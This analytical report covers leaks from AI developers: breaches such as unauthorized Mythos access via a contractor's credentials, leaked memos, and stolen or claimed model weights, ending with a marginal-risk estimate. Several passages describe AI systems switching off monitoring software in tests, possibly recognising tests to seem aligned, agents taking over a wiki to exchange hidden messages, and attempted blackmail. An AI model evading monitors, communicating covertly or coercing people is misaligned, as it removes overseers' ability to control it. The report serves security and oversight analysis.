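Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers. In March 2026 hackers got into the company through malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models. The breach therefore affected Mercor's customers through software they may not have installed themselves.

The hackers behind the Mercor breach tried to sell the data, so the breach looks like ordinary crime. A different group, which used a private channel on the chat service Discord to hunt for unreleased AI models, soon made use of some of the stolen information. The group was looking for Mythos, which the public had known about since Anthropic's blog error.

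According to IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the group guessed the model's online location using the format Anthropic had used for earlier models and details from the Mercor breach. It still needed permission to use the model. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used that person's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced Mythos.

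Bloomberg revealed the access on 21 April, after members of the group had shown its reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had been using Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, a claim that is harder to check than the access itself. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the intrusion had spread beyond them. The quoted statement does not show whether Anthropic's own monitoring had noticed the group.

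An assessment quoted by IANS Research called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". Getting access to Mythos did not require hacking abilities like the model's own. The group used the model where Anthropic or its supplier ran it and, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy the weights, so Anthropic could cut off access once it knew.

The Mercor details would have made a poor news story, and someone selecting files to embarrass Anthropic would probably have ignored them. They were useful only to people who had a contractor's login and already knew how Anthropic named its models. A developer assessing a leak therefore has to look beyond the documents likely to make headlines.

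### What the public record lacks

Outsiders discovered or revealed most of these incidents. The public heard about them quickly when outsiders already held the evidence, as when *Fortune* had Anthropic's drafts and anyone could download the Claude Code update. The 2023 theft stayed secret for much longer because only OpenAI and the hacker knew of it. Other thefts may still be secret because no employee has described them to a reporter.

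Quiet state espionage is the most obvious gap in this record, since no developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign government stole its weights or internal documents. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, which shows that developers take the threat seriously. The article also quotes the head of Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, but Strider sells intelligence on state-backed theft and so has an interest in that view.

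Developers may also miss intrusions. Hacktron said only Shopify noticed its campaign, even though it sent thousands of malformed images that crashed other companies' programs. OpenAI learned of the login flaw from the researchers, whose account cannot show whether someone else had found it earlier and not reported it.

The cases also come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reporters follow both companies closely, and both publish a lot about their own security, so this does not show that Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers protect their material better. The eight incidents also do not show which weak point is most common. Strangers can easily find publishing errors, which probably makes them look more common than stolen staff accounts.

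None of the eight incidents involved a confirmed theft of model weights. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, but Meta had already given them to outside researchers. Employees with lawful access to internal messages have passed them to reporters. The Mercor hackers wanted money, and Anthropic exposed its own drafts and code.

Nobody is known to have run a hack-and-leak operation against an AI developer, but that is little evidence of how hard it would be. Hacktron reached OpenAI's main repository and chose to stop, and whoever copied discussions from its staff forum in 2023 may still have them.

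## If internal evaluations and debates were released

Someone who has an AI developer's internal documents also needs a motive to publish them. The best evidence that such a motive might exist comes from a campaign that involved no theft. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who tried to influence American debates about technology until the company banned them.

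One group posed as ordinary Americans on X and complained that data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, were pushing up household electricity bills. It had ChatGPT draw comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on a genuine report in a regional newspaper, and posted them beside links to other genuine stories. OpenAI thinks the group's members belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

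Almost nobody responded to the posts. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 1, the lowest level on its scale, because the posts stayed on one platform and it found no sign that they had spread beyond the network. Dark Clark later reached Category 5 on the same scale. OpenAI compared the campaign with one in 2022, in which a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked the mining company Lynas over its planned rare-earths plant in Texas. In both cases the operators targeted private companies in an industry that Beijing had recently made a national priority.

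OpenAI has an interest in this story because it wants data centres built and, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, benefits if opposition looks partly foreign. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* that his team hadn't found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort. A Gallup poll had found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, so the opposition probably didn't depend on foreign influence. OpenAI's own investigator, Ben Nimmo, said that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded.

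American politicians got more use out of the Chinese campaign than its operators did. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate propagandists with links to China, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, and House Republicans had already raised similar concerns. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) predicted that reports like OpenAI's would feed the idea that foreigners were behind opposition to AI, whatever the reports concluded. After a leak, a developer's supporters could likewise treat its American critics as dupes of whichever state stole the files.

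The campaign shows that people with Chinese government clients thought it worth some effort to influence American AI policy. Whether they or similar groups would steal documents to do so is conjecture. But they tended to attach their message to genuine reporting, and a genuine memo from an AI developer would have been much more useful to them than a comic strip.

### What insiders and courts have already released

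Several internal disputes at AI developers have become public without any hacking. They are the nearest evidence of what a hostile release would do.

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a contract because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. Within hours Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a memo to his staff that called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and its employees "gullible", and somebody leaked it to The Information. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the memo angered people who had sided with Anthropic, partly because many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting the company. Amodei apologised for the tone and said that the memo did not reflect his "careful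 or considered views".

The Information thought the leak would make it harder for Anthropic to reach a compromise with the Pentagon. The leak may have done so, but the defence secretary had already announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The clearest effects were the apology and worse relations between the two companies.

The next dispute came in June and, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, stress-tested the newly released Claude Fable 5. The US government responded to the finding with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and the related Mythos 5. That month the *New York Times* also obtained internal messages among Anthropic staff, but the messages probably changed little. The government relaxed the controls after two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce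 secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited the government's work with Anthropic during that time. Because one test result had moved policy within days, such results should be attractive to thieves.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes arguments inside the two companies, based on accounts more than two dozen people gave in November. These people said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted their company to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

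It is too early to say what the interviews changed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Both companies' leaders had already expressed similar worries. In September Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The interviews mainly added the accusation against executives, which is hard to check without documents.

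Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of betraying its purpose as a nonprofit. The trial, in spring 2026, made hundreds of pieces of evidence public, including emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages. Some of it concerned safety. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reported sworn testimony from OpenAI's former chief technology officer that Altman, the chief executive, had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's safety board.

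Officials responded mainly to possible financial conflicts of interest. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for records on such conflicts, citing testimony that OpenAI's president held stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed. On 12 May Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings, worth more than $2 billion, in companies that had done business with OpenAI. The same day, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI before it sold shares to the public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman said he had recused himself from key discussions.

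The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Altman kept his job, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still on course for one of the largest share offerings in history. The judge had made clear that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI, so the trial is a poor test of how the public would react to a leaked safety evaluation.

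### Five routes to harm

A thief could quote early test results without the final ones. Developers test a model many times while it is still changing, so several true figures can exist at once. *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised the published scores of its Astra model several times within hours of announcing it, and that some improved while others worsened. Nobody is known to have stolen and published a draft safety evaluation, but the East Anglia emails are a near precedent, because readers took a technical word in them out of context.

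Dissent is easier to exploit because it needs no technical explanation. Someone objects to a release, a manager overrules the objection, and the company then tells the public that the model is safe enough. Side by side, the messages look like proof of a cover-up, even if the manager had good reasons. This has happened to climate campaigners and film executives, and the November interviews caused a milder version at AI developers. Disagreement about a dangerous product is to be expected at a careful company, and a complete absence of objections would be more worrying, but very few readers will think of that when they see the headline.

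Leaked evaluations could also help people misuse a model. They may include the wording that got past a safeguard, or a full account of what the model told a tester posing as a weapons maker. If the flaw is in a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can usually fix it, which removes much of the leak's value, but it can't recall leaked instructions. This risk is conjectural, although the Mercor breach gave strangers one of the clues they used to reach Mythos. Operators who want a scandal have no particular use for such passages, but might publish them anyway in a bulk release that nobody had read through.

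The fourth route is internal, since staff might stop writing down their concerns. The House committee's letter quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of something similar at OpenAI, where employees avoided a Slack channel about a possible $500 million investment in Helion, a fusion company that Altman part-owned, because they feared that their words "might wind up in court". That case involved litigation and an investment rather than hacking and safety, but staff who worry that their messages will be subpoenaed would probably also worry that they will be stolen.

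A company's hunt for leakers could make this worse. *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, includes a report that OpenAI's security team gave a special version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, email and documents, then fed it news articles to work out who could have seen the leaked information. Nobody has measured how many safety concerns go unwritten for such reasons. The loss would last longer than the news coverage, because the next evaluator who spots a problem may only mention it in conversation, leaving no written record for the board or a regulator.

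Finally, rival states or companies might cite leaked papers to justify going faster. A government could cite evidence of a powerful unreleased model as a reason to catch up, and a competitor could cite the developer's doubts as a reason to trust the competitor's product instead. This is conjecture, and a leak might add little, since people already argue for going faster without one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes AI executives arguing that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. When Amodei urged the industry to slow down, President Trump called such appeals a "HOAX" that would help China.

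### One draft evaluation

An invented example shows how the first of these routes might work. A developer wants to know whether its new model will interfere with the software that monitors it. Evaluators give the model maintenance jobs on a simulated company network and count the runs in which it switches the monitor off. On 3 March one of them circulates a draft report in which she writes that the model did this in 24 of 200 runs and adds, "I would not ship this."

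Her colleagues then read the records of the 24 runs. In 15 of them, the job's instructions had told the model to restart every program on the machine, which included the monitor. Excluding those 15 leaves 9 of 185 runs, or about 5 per cent. The developer fixes the instructions, trains the model for another month and tests the version it plans to release.

| | Draft, 3 March | System card, 20 April |
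|---|---|---|
| Model tested | A version from partway through training | The released version |
| Runs | 200 | 1,000 |
| Runs with the monitor switched off | 24 (12 per cent) | 6 (0.6 per cent) |
| Known faults in the test | None yet | 15 faulty runs found in the March test, instructions repaired |

At the earlier version's corrected rate, 1,000 runs would have produced about 49 cases instead of 6, so the drop is too large to be chance. The developer publishes the 0.6 per cent figure and notes in one sentence that earlier versions switched off the monitor more often.

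In June a front persona posts one page of the draft, containing the 12 per cent figure and the evaluator's remark. The page is genuine and unaltered. Journalists report that the company released the model against its own expert's advice, and their headlines give the 12 per cent figure, which is twenty times the one in the system card.

On the first morning, the developer can show that it published its final figure weeks before the leak. It can also confirm that the page is genuine by comparing it with the stored copy. If it had made hash commitments, it could prove when it wrote the later drafts. It will have more trouble showing that the March test used a different version of the model. The draft may carry a version number, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's records to learn what the number refers to.

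Proving that 15 runs were faulty would take longer still, because the developer would have to check the records for anything dangerous and then publish them. Publishing them would also reveal the design of a test it may want to use again. Even then, some readers would see a company that found reasons to discard most of a bad result after seeing it, a practice scientists rightly distrust.

The developer could not prove at any point that the lower rate meant better behaviour, because the model might have learned to recognise the test. This is a serious worry about real models, and Wright quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." A critic would be right to raise it, and could have done so after reading only the system card.

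The evaluator would be the most persuasive witness. If she said publicly that she had meant the March version and agreed with the release in April, many reporters would drop the story. She might reasonably refuse, given what happened to Phil Jones after the East Anglia emails were released, and if she did speak, some people would assume her employer had told her what to say. If she still thought the company should have held the model back, the company would have no good answer on the first day.

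Now suppose that nobody found any faulty runs, the developer never repeated the test and the system card left it out. The front persona would post the same page. A reader could check whether the system card mentioned the test, but a company can also omit a test for innocent reasons, so on the first day the honest developer and the dishonest one would look much alike.

### What the public may have a right to know

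Some people would welcome a leak because it could expose dangers that a developer has hidden. Developers do withhold information. In September 2026 Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages. Forlini reported that OpenAI confirmed it had known about this and had not reported it. If a developer hides that its model is dangerous, people outside the company bear a risk they have had no chance to judge, and a stolen document may be the only way they learn of it.

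Disclosure can also prompt companies and governments to act. In 2025 Reuters obtained a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. According to AIWI, Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. An anonymous employee supplied the document, but its contents would have been just as bad if they had come from a hacker.

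A second argument is that a developer can reduce the damage by publishing its bad news first. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it disclosed that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. The story was embarrassing and widely covered, but nobody could say the company had hidden it. In the invented example, the developer's best reply is the sentence about earlier versions.

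But candour can put a developer at a disadvantage when competitors don't match it. Fortune (2025) suggested that the reaction to Opus 4 might make other companies less forthcoming, and noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. California's SB 53 has since given the largest developers less choice about what to disclose. Publishing in advance also doesn't protect against leaks of private remarks, because no company will publish its staff's messages. Amodei's memo, for example, did its damage through its tone.

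### Why a stolen document can still mislead

The public-interest argument is strongest for a single document that reveals a hidden danger and that outsiders can verify. A hack-and-leak operation seldom provides such a document. The thief chooses what to release, and can publish the March results but leave out the April ones. The release may also be a tainted leak. The source may want something other than public safety, such as slowing another country's developers while its own continue. Since the thief will probably have broken into only one or two companies, the others will look better than they deserve.

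A court can correct some of this. In the Musk trial, each side could question the other's witnesses and introduce its own documents. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers got a witness on safety to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Readers of a leak would have seen her criticism but not this comparison.

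The same information can also come out through lawful whistleblowing. Whistleblowers also choose what to disclose, and some have grudges. But a reporter or regulator can ask an insider what happened after a draft was written, or who else saw it, and judge the answers against what that person was in a position to know. A front persona may not answer, and any answers it gives are very weak evidence.

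Insiders often use this route, mostly anonymously. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures from between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. It credits them with results that include a French police raid on xAI's offices, which came days after former employees spoke to the *Washington Post*. However, AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and the raid may have been in preparation for months before the article. The Meta case is better evidence that disclosures have an effect, because the company changed the document that the employee had disclosed.

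Speaking openly can put an employee's money at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He risked losing shares that the press valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts how, after the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI let former employees keep their shares and removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks.

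Protection still depends heavily on the employer. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, but AIWI warns that the policy's promises may not be legally binding. An index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems, and gave OpenAI and Google 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

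Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who comes across the March draft may not be covered. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would ban retaliation against anyone who reports AI risks in good faith and let them take their case to federal court, but Congress has not passed it. Without that protection, an employee with evidence of a hidden danger may decide that messaging a reporter anonymously is safer than using the official channel.

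## If model weights were published

Leaked weights would give the model itself to anyone who downloaded them, whereas a leaked safety evaluation gives readers only information about the model, and the developer can still dispute what it means. The leaker would not need a sympathetic journalist or a persona with a good story, because people who want the model will look for the link. A good reply from the developer might protect its reputation, but it would not limit what downloaders could do with the model.

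A developer can't take back a model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on servers it controlled. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI switched back to the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected file, but people who want the flaw will keep the old one.

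Outsiders who have a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and remove the safeguards built in during training. This matters most for models that developers released only with extra precautions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

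### Weights that have leaked before

The clearest case of someone stealing and publishing model weights involved NovelAI, a small company that runs a subscription service for writing stories with AI. In October 2022 it launched an anime-style image generator. Within days, an intruder had broken into the company's code repositories, and the generator's weights and source code were circulating as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers instead of a central server. NovelAI confirmed the breach.

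NovelAI had built its generator on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, so hobbyists already had free software that could run the leaked model on a home graphics card. They averaged its weights with those of other models, and the resulting models circulated for years. The thief used the method of a hack-and-leak operation but probably did not share its aim, since no demand or political message is known to have come with the release.

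The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the model, in four sizes, to researchers who applied for it. A week later someone posted a torrent link on 4chan. Within another two weeks, a programmer had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had turned the smallest version into a chat assistant for less than $600. Meta asked some sites to remove copies, but by then the files had spread widely. In July it published the model's successor for anyone to download, though whether the leak influenced that decision is conjecture.

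In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu", and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a paid model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model or trace a copy to a particular customer. A watermark does not stop people from using or sharing leaked copies.

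None of the three leaks led to a known disaster. This is weak reassurance about the leading models of 2026, because none of the leaked models could break into well-defended software or give expert help with weapons. The number of people who can run a leaked model may also grow quickly, as it did with LLaMA when volunteers compressed the model and wrote software for cheaper machines.

### The status of confirmed theft

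By early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights, but people in the industry still worry about it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers, who gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, as the paper discloses.

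Some people think states already have the models. After strangers gained access to Claude Mythos through a contractor in April, a security executive named Lindner told Fortune that if a "random Discord online forum" could get in, China must have too. Lindner was guessing, and nobody has reported that the strangers copied the model's weights.

A more direct claim appeared on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. In *numbat*, an anonymous uploader, burner22, offered what purported to be an unfinished Anthropic model, copied partway through training. The uploader answered "Is this real?" with "Yes" and invited others to make copies. The page described 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes, and by the start of November it showed 5,846 downloads in a month.

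The evidence on the page is poor. The uploader pointed out that "numbat" was the codename of an unreleased Anthropic model in the Claude Code source that leaked in March, but a hoaxer could have taken the name from that source, which anyone could read. The uploader also said the files had consistent sizes and formats, which a hoaxer could achieve by filling them with suitable random numbers. Finally, the uploader said the design matched expectations for such a model, but a hoaxer could have made it match.

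A better test would be to run the model. A partly trained language model should continue a sentence sensibly, while random weights would produce gibberish. But the uploader says that just holding the weights in memory takes about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so very few people could try this. Anyone who did would also have to run the uploader's code, which could contain malware, as some copies of the Claude Code leak did. Sensible output would still not prove theft, because the uploader could have relabelled somebody else's open-weight model.

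Anthropic could compare the files with its own, but outsiders would have to trust its answer. The claim remains unproven, and the episode suggests that faking a theft of weights is much easier than checking whether one happened.

### Keep or publish

A state that steals model weights usually gains more by keeping them secret than by publishing them. If it keeps them secret, its other rivals don't get the model and the developer may not know about the theft. Publication gives everyone the model and prompts the developer to look for the intruder, which would probably end the state's access to the developer's network. Continued access is more valuable than any one copy because new models replace old ones within months.

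How much a state gains by keeping stolen weights to itself depends on how many chips it has to run the model. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. China could run a stolen American model for its intelligence services and its best laboratories, though probably not for as many users as the developer serves. A state with very few chips would gain less from keeping the weights, so it would lose less by publishing them. Even so, a few dozen chips might be enough to help its hackers.

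A thief could also use the model for some months and then publish it. By that time, open-weight models would have caught up with much of what it could do, so the release would do less damage. A state that wants to cause as much harm as possible has to publish early, when keeping the model secret would benefit it most. I therefore expect publication mainly from people who can't use the model well, or who care more about hurting the developer than about using the model. Nobody is known to have faced this choice with a leading model, so this is conjecture.

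A rival might publish a leading developer's stolen weights to erase its lead. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of a second and a year ahead of a third. If the third steals and releases the leader's weights, all three can use the same model, and the third gains the most. The second has less reason to do this because it would lose its own lead over the third. The incentive is therefore strongest for a company in last place, or for a government whose companies already give their models away. Even then, the thief could catch up by studying the weights in private without helping anyone else, so it would publish only if it wanted to destroy the leader's business more than it wanted a lead of its own.

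A saboteur could benefit from a release even if nobody ever ran the model, because it would show customers, investors and regulators that the developer could not protect its most valuable asset. The release would do the most damage just before a share sale or a vote on AI legislation. Afterwards, people might blame the developer for any crime in which someone used the model. Sabotage is the motive that best fits a hack-and-leak operation, and a saboteur might need only enough of the file to force the developer to confirm that it was genuine.

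An activist might publish weights believing that such powerful technology should not belong to a few companies. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models spread power more widely, and that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best available. But developers who open their models can test them first and decide what to leave out, while an activist with stolen weights can do little of that. Activists who wanted only to expose poor security could show a reporter a small part of the weights and delete the rest.

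Extortionists might publish stolen weights if the developer refused to pay, as they do with other stolen files. With weights, they could also look for another buyer, since a foreign government or an unscrupulous company might pay more than the developer. They would then publish only if no sale went through. Even if the developer paid, it could never be sure that the extortionists had deleted every copy.

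### The Shadow Brokers

The closest precedent for publishing a stolen capability began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. It put them up for auction and received almost nothing. Over the following months it tried other ways to sell them, released some files, and complained about the lack of buyers. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the group, though many researchers suspected Russia.

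One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take over a computer across a network without its owner clicking on anything. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had warned the company. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other Windows tools on 14 April for anyone to download.

On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, almost all of them without the patch. The British health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

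NotPetya followed on 27 June. It started from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software, then used EternalBlue and a second leaked tool to spread inside company networks. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. The Shadow Brokers' leak does not account for all of the damage, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to reach computers that had the patch.

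The people who published the tools did not need to attack anybody, because others, including at least two states, used the tools to do so. WannaCry came 28 days after the tools were published, and NotPetya came after 74. Both attacks would have fallen within a lead of only three months over open-weight models.

The analogy fails in several respects. EternalBlue was a small program that ran on an ordinary computer, while a leading model needs expensive hardware. EternalBlue also did only one thing, which Microsoft could stop by fixing one flaw, but no patch can protect against all of a model's general abilities. In cybersecurity, though, defenders can use the same model to find flaws and fix them first. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview helped trusted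 defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders have no comparable way to protect people against a new pathogen, so the analogy is weakest for biological weapons.

Patches also give less protection than they did in 2017, when Windows users had almost two months to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of some security fixes before it ships them to users. The model used these fixes to find the flaws and built attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. It succeeded against six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker with a similar model could attack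 before users had an update to install.

### Estimating the marginal risk

The harm a leak would add, its marginal risk, depends on what people could already do with public models. A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

added harm = *T* × *N* × *h*

Here *T* is the number of months until open-weight models match the stolen model, *N* is the number of people or groups able to run the stolen model for harmful purposes, and *h* is the average extra harm each does per month because they have it. If open-weight models already match the stolen model, *T* is zero and so is the added harm.

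Researchers have measured *T* better than the other two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that scores models from different years on a common scale to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day while no better open-weight model appeared.

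Other measures give different estimates. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests partly because developers can train their models towards tests whose questions they have seen.

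The relevant gap between open-weight and closed models is the gap in dangerous abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A general index would suggest a gap half as long. Nobody seems to have made a similarly precise estimate for biology, where the consequences could be worse.

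The number of people who could run a stolen model is harder to estimate. A model the size of numbat would fill about 85 chips, based on the figures given for it. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, running it would cost about $255 an hour, or about $6,000 a day. Few hobbyists would pay that, but many criminal groups could, and a smaller model would cost far less. The Firefox experiments suggest that an attacker might not need to run it for long. But reputable hosting companies would probably refuse to offer stolen weights, so fewer people would use them than an open-weight model of the same size. *N* would be smallest on the first day and would grow as volunteers compressed the model, as they did with LLaMA.

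The weakest of the three numbers is *h*, and the best available evidence for it comes from GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in August 2026. In tests described in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The release therefore resembled a leak of Mythos Preview, at least for hacking, and publishing stolen Mythos Preview weights in September would have added very little. Blanco also reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's finding that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

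That evidence is weaker than it looks, because attackers rarely reveal which model they used and investigators often can't tell. Lambert himself soon had doubts. Later in October, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been exploited, and disclosure may mean that defenders found it before attackers did. Lambert thought a suspected multibillion-dollar theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was poor evidence of new harm, since that industry had a long history of such thefts.

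Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups could run the stolen model and that they did an average of $10,000 each in extra damage a month, with most doing none. Both numbers are invented, and only the gaps in the first two rows come from measurements.

| Stolen model | *T*, in months | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| As far ahead as Raschka's general gap | 3 | $30 million |
| As far ahead as Barry's gap for hacking | 6.5 | $65 million |
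| Four months ahead of any public model at hacking | 10.5 | $105 million |

The last row is for a model that its developer has not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic has acknowledged having a model more capable than Mythos 5 that it did not plan to sell. The four-month figure is a guess. For a model already on sale, the gap starts at its release, so if a thief published the weights a month later, about two months of a three-month gap would remain.

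The product probably overstates the harm in one way, because the stolen model's advantage would shrink as better open-weight models appeared. If it shrank steadily to nothing over the period, the harm would be half the figures in the table. The product probably understates the harm in another way, because other developers could study the stolen weights or train their own models on the stolen model's answers. Open-weight models would then improve faster, and the extra harm would continue after they had caught up with the stolen model.

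Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about *h*. If one of the 1,000 groups used the model for an attack like NotPetya, causing $10 billion of damage, during the six and a half months of the hacking gap, the average over all 6,500 group-months would rise from $10,000 to about $1.5 million. We can't infer how likely such an attack is from a few quiet weeks after the release of GLM-5.3.

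## What developers can prepare

Published weights cannot be recalled, so nearly all useful preparation for them goes into preventing theft. Theft of internal documents is hard to prevent because many employees need to read them, but a developer can reduce what a thief could reveal and prepare its response in advance.

There is little evidence on how developers can best prevent theft or limit the damage from a leak. Advice on prevention comes mostly from expert estimates and a few laboratory experiments, and advice on limiting damage comes from a handful of leaks at other kinds of organisation.

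### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from the American research organisation RAND, which interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to reach a developer's weights (RAND, 2024). RAND estimated which attackers could use each one, then described five corresponding levels of protection, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of what the developer adds | Cost to the developer |
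|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur working for several days | $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates | Low, using ordinary commercial products |
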